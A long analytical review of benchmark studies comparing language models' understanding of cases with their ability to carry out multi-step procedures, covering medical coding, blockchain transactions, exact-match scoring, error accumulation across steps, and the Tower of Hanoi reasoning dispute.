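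Human coders do not always agree on the codes for a case, so even a perfect model could not score 100%. Soni and colleagues accept this but argue that disagreement alone cannot explain such low partial scores. Their argument is convincing for the partial scores but less so for the 1% score. They do not report how often two coders produce the same list, so we don't know what a second human would score.

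The paper's worked example has a questionable label. The hospital's discharge diagnosis was constipation caused by an opioid, but the reference list has K59.00, the code for unspecified constipation. The 2019 manual also has K59.03, for constipation caused by a drug. A model that chose this more accurate code would fail the case.

The sentencing labels are more reliable, since people checked that the documents supported each one, but they come from memoranda in which one side, usually the prosecution, proposed an offence level. The average errors of two to three levels are serious because a difference of three can add tens of months to the recommended term. In the set-up with specialised workers, a content filter blocked 35 of the 200 cases before the model answered. If the 14.5% counts these as failures, the model was right in 29 of the 165 cases it answered, or 17.6%, which would be the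 best result of the four.

Soni and colleagues examined 50 unsuccessful runs with the browsing tools, half from each task, and labelled each by its first visible mistake. In seven runs, the model stopped too early. In five, all sentencing cases, it missed a required element such as a mandatory reduction. They classified the other 38 as "global inconsistency". In medical coding, this usually means that the model started from the wrong index entry or family of codes and then followed the manual quite coherently from there.

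Such a run is more like a wrong diagnosis followed by a competent procedure than the reverse. Soni and colleagues conclude that access to the relevant information is not enough, and that staying consistent through a long procedure is harder. However, they did not try to separate failures to find the right rule from failures to apply it, or test understanding on its own. Their results strongly suggest that GPT-5 was unreliable at long procedures, but they are only weak evidence that it understood the cases it got wrong.

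### Blockchain transactions

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common. Users change it by sending transactions, many of which call a function in a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger. A mistaken transaction can lose money irreversibly. Researchers can test a model safely by running its transactions on a private copy of the ledger, so graders can judge a procedure by its result.

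*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 62 single-step tasks and 45 multi-step tasks. A single-step task needs one action, such as sending 15% of an account's balance to someone. A multi-step task needs two to six actions, such as approving the use of a token, swapping it for another and depositing the result. Each model attempted every task five times.

Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher on multi-step tasks than on single-step tasks, so longer procedures were not always harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 88.0 out of 100 on multi-step tasks and 69.0 on single-step tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 80.9 and 49.5.

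The main reason is probably that the model gets only one attempt at writing the code in a single-step task, whereas in a multi-step task it first makes a plan, then sees the result of each transaction and can look up balances or try again. Extra rounds lower the score, but a model that needs four rounds for a three-step task still gets 75.

The single-step scores may also be too low because some tasks are faulty. On 13 single-step tasks, no model scored 60 or more in 100 attempts at each task. All 13 are requests for information, such as the details of a token, but single-step answers must take the form of a transaction. Looking something up doesn't require a transaction, so the answer format may be causing the low scores. Without those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would average up to 87 on single steps, almost the same as its multi-step score.

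The other seven models did worse on multi-step tasks, some of them far worse. Devstral-2512, a programming model, fell from 46.7 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues attribute such large drops to repeated format errors, such as leaving out the line that loads a required software library. These models failed at the procedure more because of the code's format than because of the steps they chose.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *INTENT2TX*, object that the requests in EVM-QuestBench resemble step-by-step instructions, while real users state a goal. They built their own benchmark of 29,921 single-step and 1,575 multi-step tasks from 300 days of activity on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. For each real transaction, a language model wrote a request that could have led to it. The 16 models tested had to turn these requests back into transactions by naming the contract, the function and every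 parameter.

On single-step tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.53 out of 1 for choosing the contract and function and 0.51 for the parameters, with partial credit allowed on both. Only 1% of its answers passed the strict test, which requires every parameter to match the original transaction. When the prompt included three similar examples, the partial-credit scores rose to 0.87 and 0.90, and the strict pass rate rose to 41%.

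Pan and colleagues then ran the single-step transactions and compared the results. Claude Opus 4.5's transactions had the same effect as the original 47% of the time without examples and 71% of the time with them. Exact match had therefore rejected many answers that did what the user asked, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it substantially underestimates what the models can do.

Some reference answers contain details that no model could infer from the request. One user asks to swap 0.0534 ETH, Ethereum's currency, for at least a set amount of another token. The original transaction also had an expiry time, which the request does not mention. Another user asks to send 15,107,747.49 SPELL tokens, but the original amount had 18 decimal places. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly dropped the 0.49, but it would have failed the strict test even if it had sent exactly the amount requested.

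The examples in the prompt may also have revealed part of the answer. Pan and colleagues chose them mainly by how well their contract and function matched the task's, but this information is often missing from the request. If they took the task's contract and function from the reference answer, the improvement overstates how much examples would help in practice.

With examples, all 16 models had a lower strict pass rate on multi-step tasks than on single-step ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 41% on single-step tasks and 29% on multi-step ones. The score is averaged over steps, so the gap is not caused by requiring every step to be right. But without examples, 12 of the 16 models did slightly better on multi-step tasks, so the kinds of transaction may matter as much as the number of transactions.

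### Which studies compare understanding with procedure

Four of the five studies mainly compare a score that gives credit for parts of the work with one that requires the whole to be right. The exception is EVM-QuestBench, where most models did better on the longer tasks. None of the five studies reports how well people do on the same cases.

Only Shi and colleagues score understanding and action separately on the same case. Zeng and colleagues use the same projects for both scores, but compare writing parts of a program with writing all of it. Yang and colleagues compare different tasks under different conditions. The studies of manuals and Ethereum transactions come somewhat closer to separating understanding from action, since finding the main diagnosis or the right contract requires some understanding of the case. But these scores are for parts of the final answer, and a model could understand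 a patient's illness and still look up the wrong code.

Shi and colleagues publish only the two averages. Every reply in their benchmark contains both the fields and the action, so they could also count how often a model got all the fields right and still chose the wrong action.

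## The view that strict scoring produces most of the gap

A repair takes several steps, and the telecom benchmark probably gave it no credit unless every step matched the reference, whereas a diagnosis only had to get one answer right. On this view, models handle each step of a repair about as well as they diagnose faults, and most of the gap comes from how graders count mistakes.

### What exact match does to several steps

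Suppose a reference procedure has k steps, and each step of a model's answer independently matches the reference with probability p. The answer passes exact-match scoring only if every step matches, so its chance of passing is p^k.

| Steps in the reference (k) | p = 0.95 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |

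Under strict scoring, a model that matches 80% of steps therefore looks competent on single steps but nearly useless on ten-step procedures, because it would match all ten steps only about 11% of the time if steps succeeded or failed independently. Real steps probably aren't independent, so this figure is only a baseline.

The formula can also be used to calculate the match rate per step from a score. The one reference repair that Xiao and colleagues print has three steps. If every reference repair had three steps, the best model's score of 30.7% would require a match rate of only 67% per step, and the average score of 13.9% would require 52%. With five steps, the rates would be 79% and 67%. The paper does not report how long the references are, so the real rates are unknown.

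The eight models averaged 55% on diagnosis. If the references do have three steps, the models matched a repair step almost as often as they named the right cause. Diagnosis can also be graded as strictly as repair. I calculate from the published scores that the models would have averaged about 19% on diagnosis if the benchmark had grouped the questions into random batches of three and given credit only when a model got all three right. That is only five points more than they scored on repairs.

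This shows that strict scoring could produce a gap of roughly the right size, but not that it did, because any score can be converted into a per-step match rate. The results of the benchmark's tool invocation task are also hard to explain by strict scoring. That task required exact matches for both workflows and repairs, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94% on workflows and under 6% on repairs. If each had three steps, the model matched 98% of workflow steps and 38% of repair steps. At a 98% match rate, repairs would need about 140 steps each to score that low, so something must make repair steps harder to match.

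### Several valid repairs and one reference

One possible cause of the gap is the number of valid answers. In the formula, p is the chance of matching the reference answer, which can be much lower than the chance of being right when several answers are valid.

On the Harbour Street ticket, an engineer can check the alarm first or not, and can respond to a failed repair by trying again or by calling someone. These two choices give four sensible procedures. An engineer who always picks one of the four, without knowing which one the benchmark stores, would score 25% on average. A third two-way choice would halve the score to 12.5%. This problem affects diagnosis less, since a fault usually has one main cause.

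*DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents while they work, makes the same criticism of existing evaluators, most of which compare an agent's run with a single reference path. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. The models it tests receive a task and a list of tools, and write either the next few actions or a whole plan. A judge model sees a reference answer but is told to check for "solvability", not similarity to that answer.

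To test the judge, people annotated 720 answers and found 54 that were correct but took a different route from the reference. The paper's accuracy figures for its judges imply that 413 of the 720 were correct, so about 13% of the correct answers took another route. A grader that accepted only the reference route would have lowered the overall score from 57% to 50%.

A loss of seven points is small compared with the 41-point telecom gap. Exact-match scoring could cause a larger loss, since an answer can take the same route as the reference and still differ by a parameter or an extra check. The reference was still useful to the judge as an example, as the judge's agreement with people fell from 92% to 81% without it.

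### The earlier dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about all-or-nothing scores in a separate debate over how abilities grow with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

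Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's average error per token, its loss, tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For illustration, they assume that

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

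The chance of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. If the answer has k tokens and all must be right, accuracy is about p^k. The expected number of wrong tokens is about k(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

If an answer has five tokens and successively larger models get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, accuracy on the whole answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden new ability. The average number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but find that treating them as independent reproduces the published curves.

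Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether strict scoring produces apparent jumps in ability, using arithmetic problems and four models of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When answers of four or five digits had to match exactly, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct them, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In a large collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

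Later work found that some jumps in performance remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of multiple-choice exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right option. Performance still rose sharply only after the model's training loss fell below a certain point.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored each answer on its worst token, so a single bad token still lowered the score, as in exact match, but without a sharp threshold. Models trained to add numbers still fell into two separate groups, one good and one bad, so the threshold alone did not create the split. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps in performance but not all.

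That dispute was about model size, so it does not settle why repair scores are lower than diagnosis scores. But researchers can use the same method to study this gap, by keeping a model's answers fixed, changing the scoring rule and measuring how much of the gap remains.

### Rescoring plans and agent runs

Sun and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The strict score is the percentage of answers with no errors. The grade runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how serious the errors are. The table gives both for five of the twelve models, along with averages I calculated for all twelve.

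| Model | Next actions, strict | Whole plan, strict | Next actions, grade | Whole plan, grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 74.5% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 64.1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 19.5% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 60.2% | 21.8% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 38.8% | 8.4% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Average of twelve | 62.1% | 34.9% | 0.75 | 0.69 |

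Under strict scoring, whole plans score 27 points lower than next actions. Under grading on a 100-point scale, the difference is 6 points, and GPT-5 scores higher on whole plans. This compares short procedures with long ones, not diagnosis with repair, but the result is what one would expect if strict scoring produced most of the execution gap.

But part of the change comes from the grading scales. A whole plan that fails because it lacks one key component can still get 0.6, while a next action with one major error gets 0.2. The grades also do not mean that the failed plans would have worked. If GPT-4o's correct plans all received a 1, its failed plans averaged about 0.53, which on the paper's scale is between a plan with a broken sequence and one that is on the right track but fails.

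Sun and colleagues also had three models carry out their plans in τ²-bench, a simulator of customer service work. The judge passed only 35% of GPT-4o's plans, but GPT-4o earned an average reward of 0.56 out of 1 when it acted on them. Revising the plans in response to criticism raised the models' pass rates by 30 to 40 percentage points, but their rewards by only 0.03 to 0.07. Many of the flaws that led the judge to fail a plan apparently made little difference when a model acted on it. However, an agent in a simulator sees the result of each action and can depart from a bad plan, whereas a machine that runs a script as written cannot.

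*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) rescored 4,455 existing agent runs. A language model turned each task's instructions and official test into a checklist, and a second model marked each item using only the run's log. In one task, three runs failed the official test but met three, five and nine of the nine requirements.

They also compared runs in which the agent had a "skill", a written package of procedural knowledge, with otherwise matching runs without one. In 879 pairs, both runs failed. The skill raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Pass rates therefore missed large changes in about 40% of these pairs, but the changes went in both directions, so they are not evidence that pass rates understate the overall benefit of skills.

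In the same study, people who read the logs without knowing the official results rated failed runs 7.88 out of 10 for progress and successful ones 8.86. These ratings support the strict-scoring view less than they first seem to because, according to Qin and colleagues, a log does not always show what is wrong with the finished product. In the run that met all nine requirements, the file the agent saved failed the official test.

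*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest difference between strict and partial scores. In each of its 110 tasks, an agent researches a subject on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks but scored roughly 35% to 70% on three measures of partial success.

One task, a school presentation on the history of video games, has 22 separate checks, including the colour of the title and the position of each citation. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each check would complete the task only 10% of the time. Strict scoring also magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. The automatic grader agreed with an expert on 82 of 100 sampled checks. If a grader wrongly rejected one in twenty satisfied checks, a perfect presentation with 22 checks would pass only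 32% of the time.

### Why partial credit may not rescue a procedure

Gill and colleagues found that mistakes in visual steps often made a document unusable even when the agent had completed more than half of the other steps, and they do not conclude that their agents were nearly successful. Qin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent had to publish a software package on a local server. The agent earned four points out of six for getting the package's name, version, import and function right, but it never built a package that others could install or started the server.

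An operator would also object to a repair with two of three steps correct if the cell stayed out of service. Hospital billing and sentencing need a complete answer too. Soni and colleagues defend exact match on these grounds, writing that it is "not meant to summarize partial progress". Strict scoring can fail an answer that is mostly correct, but GPT-5 missed most of the correct codes, so it would score poorly even with partial credit.

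Partial credit can also be too generous. *Ego2World* (2026), a test of planning in simulated kitchens, records how many of the reference's types of action an agent attempted, but does not use this figure to rank agents. An agent that tries to open the wrong object, or fails to open the right one, has still attempted that type of action. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gives partial credit but sets the score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. A telecom grader could do the same, ignoring an unnecessary alarm check but failing any repair that might leave a cell dead with nobody informed. This would take more work than storing one answer, because someone would have to decide which steps are mandatory for each fault.

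### What would distinguish this view from the others

The other three explanations also predict low scores under exact match, and partial credit would raise scores whichever one is right. An answer with one step that differs from the reference gets the same partial credit whether that step is wrong or just a harmless variation.

If strict scoring produces most of the gap, many of the rejected repairs should clear the fault when someone runs them, whereas most should fail if the models made real mistakes. The strict-scoring view also predicts that experienced engineers from another operator would score badly under the same marking, because they would not know which of several sound repairs the benchmark had stored. Adding more valid references for each ticket should then raise both models' and engineers' scores.

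Xiao and colleagues report none of these tests. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues' Ethereum study. When the prompt included examples, 41% of Claude Opus 4.5's single transactions matched the original exactly and 71% had the same effect. If every exact match also had the right effect, about half of the transactions rejected by strict scoring still worked. The share is similar without examples. This test involved single actions, not whole procedures.

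## The view that small errors accumulate over many steps

On this view, a model can do every step of a procedure but makes an occasional mistake, and a long procedure gives it many chances to make one. The p^k formula applies here too, but p is now the chance that a step is correct rather than that it matches the reference.

A model can also fail at a long procedure because it chose the wrong steps or lacked a fact. To rule out those causes, researchers give the model the complete procedure and all the knowledge it needs, and vary the procedure's length.

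### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used arithmetic for this. Each procedure starts from two numbers, x and y, and each step combines two earlier values:

1. A = x + y
2. B = A − y
3. C = B ÷ y
4. D = C × A
5. E = D − B

With x = 8 and y = 2, the answer is 32. The prompt tells the model to carry out the steps in order, show its working and mark its final answer. The benchmark has 55,000 procedures of 5 to 95 steps. The 15 models tested range from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters but do not include the leading commercial models.

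Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Six models lost more than 55 points. Two others, Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B, scored 2% or less overall and so had little room to fall.

Ten of the models usually showed their working, and a program checked each step against the model's own earlier values. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in the shortest procedures to 28% in the longest, but the number completed rose from about 4 to about 27. Using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step made up 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest.

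Procedures were harder when they required the model to look further back. In the easiest version, each step uses only the previous result and y; in the hardest, a step can use any of the last seven results. Panda and colleagues report that this lowered average accuracy by about 24 points, but their table for outputs with visible working has a smaller drop, from 32.4% to 22.1%.

Wrong calculations explain only part of the lower scores on long procedures. The share of outputs with no readable answer rose by 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, which could account for more than half of the 43-point fall in accuracy. The prompt may have contributed, because it includes an instruction to give all the intermediate steps and another that the output "must contain only the tagged answer". In one example, Mistral 7B answered 12, then worked through the steps and reached the correct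 value, 8, but the grader counted the 12. But such cases were rare, and accepting any later marked answer hardly changed the average score.

Strict scoring also accounts for some of the measured errors. The median answer to the multiplication-only procedures is about 6 × 10^31, and the grader checks answers to three decimal places. In the check of individual steps, the share of steps that Magistral, another Mistral model, completed before its first error rose from 52% to 85% when values within 1% were accepted instead of 0.1%. But even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 60% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 34% on those of 85 to 95.

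### Whether the error rate is constant

The simplest version of this view is that a model is equally likely to make a mistake at every step. The average scores seem to contradict this, because they fall too slowly as procedures get longer. A score of 63% on five-step procedures implies that a model gets each step right 91% of the time. At that rate, only about 0.02% of 95-step procedures would succeed, but the actual figure was 20%.

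This comparison is misleading because the average combines very different models. The table shows the effect for two hypothetical models that each have a constant error rate.

| | Chance of getting a step right | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 99% | 95% | 38% |
| Weak model | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| Average of the two | | 64% | 19% |
| One rate fitted to the 5-step score | 91% | 63% | 0.02% |
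| Average reported by Panda and colleagues | | 63% | 20% |

The weak model fails almost every long procedure, so the average at 95 steps depends on the strong one. Two constant error rates come close to the published averages, while a single rate is off by a factor of more than a thousand. A single model's average has the same problem, because the procedures differ in difficulty. Models scored 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some long procedures also have a shortcut. When every step adds y to the previous result, the answer after 95 steps is x + 95y.

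The step-by-step check fits a constant error rate better. A 96% chance of getting each step right would produce the 89% figure for five steps and about 25% for 95 steps, close to the actual 28%. But this figure also combines ten models, and differences between them could hide an error rate that rises during a procedure.

The share of runs without a mistake falls over time whether the error rate is constant or rising, so that share alone cannot show which is happening. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) avoids this problem by following one small model, Qwen3-8B, through 20 runs of 400 steps and measuring the error rate for each part of the task separately. At each step, the model receives a record with a code and two numbers. It must reply with the number of records so far, the code and the sum, or report a duplicate if the code has appeared before.

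The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

That rise seems to come from harder steps later in the run, when the original record can be 150 or 300 steps back and there are more old codes to confuse with a new one. When the original was only 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second.

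### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues designed, the steps do not get harder in this way, but the error rate still rises. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If each step had a constant 99% chance of being right, it would take 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake. The models could look up numbers and add pairs almost perfectly when they did either alone, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

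As a run goes on, the prompt gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of these two changes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

The experiment found both effects. Even when all the previous answers were correct, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, although the prompt did not get longer. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still did worse after wrong answers.

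Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. This may be because the models work out each update without referring to their earlier answers, or because reinforcement learning trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few additions without it, while the related reasoning model R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy.

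The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on simulated household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on general research questions. They counted runs in which an agent kept repeating an unsuccessful action, but this repetition could have other causes.

An early mistake can also ruin a procedure without causing further mistakes. Serval added 10 to the model's count partway through each of 20 runs, and the model continued from the wrong number every time. When each message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model always returned to it within two steps. An agent on the Harbour Street ticket might similarly write down the wrong board number and then carry out every later step correctly on that board. A harness that stores the board number could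 prevent this.

Self-conditioning is unlikely to explain the low repair scores in the telecom benchmark, since all eight models ran in reasoning mode.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument about long procedures in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks, or 255 moves.

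The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same point. They found the same in Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of coloured checkers, and concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the design of the tests. Long solutions could exceed the maximum length of a model's output, and some models stopped writing out moves because the list was getting too long. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the graders had marked models as failing those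 versions.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen could not afford many trials. This suggests that the models knew the method, but it does not show that they could carry it out themselves, move by move.

The output limit turned out to be a weak explanation. Lawsen's first version overestimated how much text the models had to write. The corrected estimate was that a model with room for 64,000 tokens could write out the moves for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point where performance collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues added in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle usually came at around move 40. They dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles but reported that most models failed with just three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

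Early mistakes are evidence against the output limit as an explanation, but they are consistent with accumulating errors. If each move had a 1% chance of a mistake, half of all attempts would go wrong within 69 moves. A small constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time, and at a constant error rate it would solve the nine-disk puzzle about 3% of the time. Supplying the algorithm would also make little difference if the model already knew it and made its mistakes while carrying it out.

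Other results do not fit a constant error rate per step. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. It was also nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the output limit no longer mattered, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, the length of the solution was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

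In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They supplied the strategy and asked for each move in a new prompt that contained only the current position and the previous move. Under these conditions, the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. For every move, the harness collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a model is wrong once in a thousand attempts and its mistakes are independent, this rule picks the wrong move about once in a billion times.

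Voting on each move works less well when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, typically by leaving out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Voting solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour but only 16% with 12, because the majority was wrong on the hard moves. Having the model predict several moves ahead when its proposed moves differed, and combining those predictions, raised the success rate with 12 from 16% to 56%. The hard moves differed from model to model.

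In these experiments, the error rate stayed roughly constant when every step was similar and the model started each one afresh. In the other cases, errors depended more on a few hard steps or the model's earlier answers than on the total number of steps.

### Comparing a long task with its parts

Longer real-world tasks often have harder steps as well as more steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on scenes with 13 stages as it did on short tasks. This result alone does not show whether errors accumulated or the longer scenes were harder to build.

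Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose testing this by running the same agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct state, and multiplying the success rates to predict its success on the whole task. An agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, something besides ordinary accumulation is making the long task harder. Researchers have to multiply the rates within each task before averaging, for the same reason that the pooled arithmetic scores are misleading.

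No study they discuss makes the full comparison, but some, such as ChainSWE, come close. ChainSWE has coding agents fix a series of bugs in one project, and compares agents that start each bug from correct code with agents that continue from their own earlier changes. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from correct code and 36.5% when continuing from their own changes. Of 663 later failures, 318 were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from correct code. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but the 22-point drop in the average suggests that earlier changes caused many of them.

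### Procedures of only a few steps

Small errors greatly reduce a model's success rate only over many steps. If a model got each step of a repair right 95% of the time, it would take about 38 steps for its success rate to fall to 13.9%, the average repair score in the telecom benchmark. Unless most reference repairs are much longer than the three-step one in the paper, the models must have had a large chance of failing each step, either because they made real mistakes or because the marking was strict.

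The problem is especially clear for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was tested on both benchmarks. On some of the easier arithmetic procedures, ranging from 5 to 95 steps, it got every step right 99.3% of the time and gave the correct final answer 96.8% of the time. Its score on the full arithmetic benchmark was lower, at 57%, but still about ten times its 5.6% on telecom repairs. The arithmetic prompt supplies the steps, whereas the telecom prompt requires the model to choose them, so a low error rate in following instructions is weak evidence of how well a model chooses what to do.

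The compositionality gap is similarly hard to explain under this view, because a model that only makes occasional errors should rarely fail when it combines two steps it can do separately.

A defender of the view could reply that the written steps also involve unwritten decisions. Before choosing a single repair command, a model may have to work out which board is faulty, which version of the tool applies and whether the alarm is still active. A three-step repair could therefore involve dozens of decisions, each of which could go wrong. But nobody has counted these hidden decisions, and a large enough number of them could explain almost any score. Building a workflow in the same benchmark presumably requires hidden decisions too, yet most of the models did well at it.

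## The view that models have the facts but do not act on them

On this view, a model that fails at a procedure can correctly state the information it needs but does not use it when choosing what to do. On the Harbour Street ticket, such a model could answer that board 3 has lost its clock signal and that `repair_clock` restores it, and still begin by restarting the whole base station. One bad choice would make the repair fail, even if the procedure had only a few steps and the scoring were lenient.

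### Early evidence from games

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes this gap in models playing computer games. In NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, the models often left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game. When asked in a separate conversation what happens if a player leaves from the first level, they answered correctly. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it identified rotten food as very dangerous when asked. Models also died from overeating even when the prompt advised against it.

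The paper does not count how often a model made a mistake that it could identify as dangerous when asked. A direct question about rotten food is also an easier test, because it draws attention to the danger, while an agent in the middle of a game has to think of it unprompted.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* measured the gap in a much simpler game. The model sees several buttons, each with its own hidden average reward, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. The researchers had it use the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives each button this score:

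score = average reward so far + √(1 / number of presses)

A button that has averaged 0.54 over four presses scores 1.04, and one that has averaged 1.13 over three presses scores 1.71. Buttons the player has never pressed come first.

Google's Gemma 2 27B played 64 of these games, writing out the rule and calculating the scores before each press. It identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time. But the paper reports that, after correct reasoning, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. These two shares are uncertain because the paper also describes the 87% as the sum of the row that contains them. If so, they are shares of all decisions, and the shares after correct reasoning are 24% and 67%. The introduction gives 64% for greedy choices. On any of these figures,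 the model made the greedy choice more than twice as often as the right one.

The failure is narrower than the term "knowing-doing gap" suggests. Once a player has tried every button, the best button tried is the best one overall, so the greedy choice is correct. The greedy mistakes must therefore have happened while at least one button was still untried. The model kept returning to familiar buttons instead of trying new ones, and each of those presses counted as a separate mistake. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it nearly matched the UCB rule.

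Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made smaller versions of Gemma 2 explore more. The researchers trained the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on the models' own written reasoning, using the game's payments as the reward. Both chose better buttons afterwards, and the smaller one tried 12% more buttons. Adding a bonus for trying new buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The paper concludes that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it reports the gap only for the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, so the evidence for this conclusion is mainly that the trained models played better.

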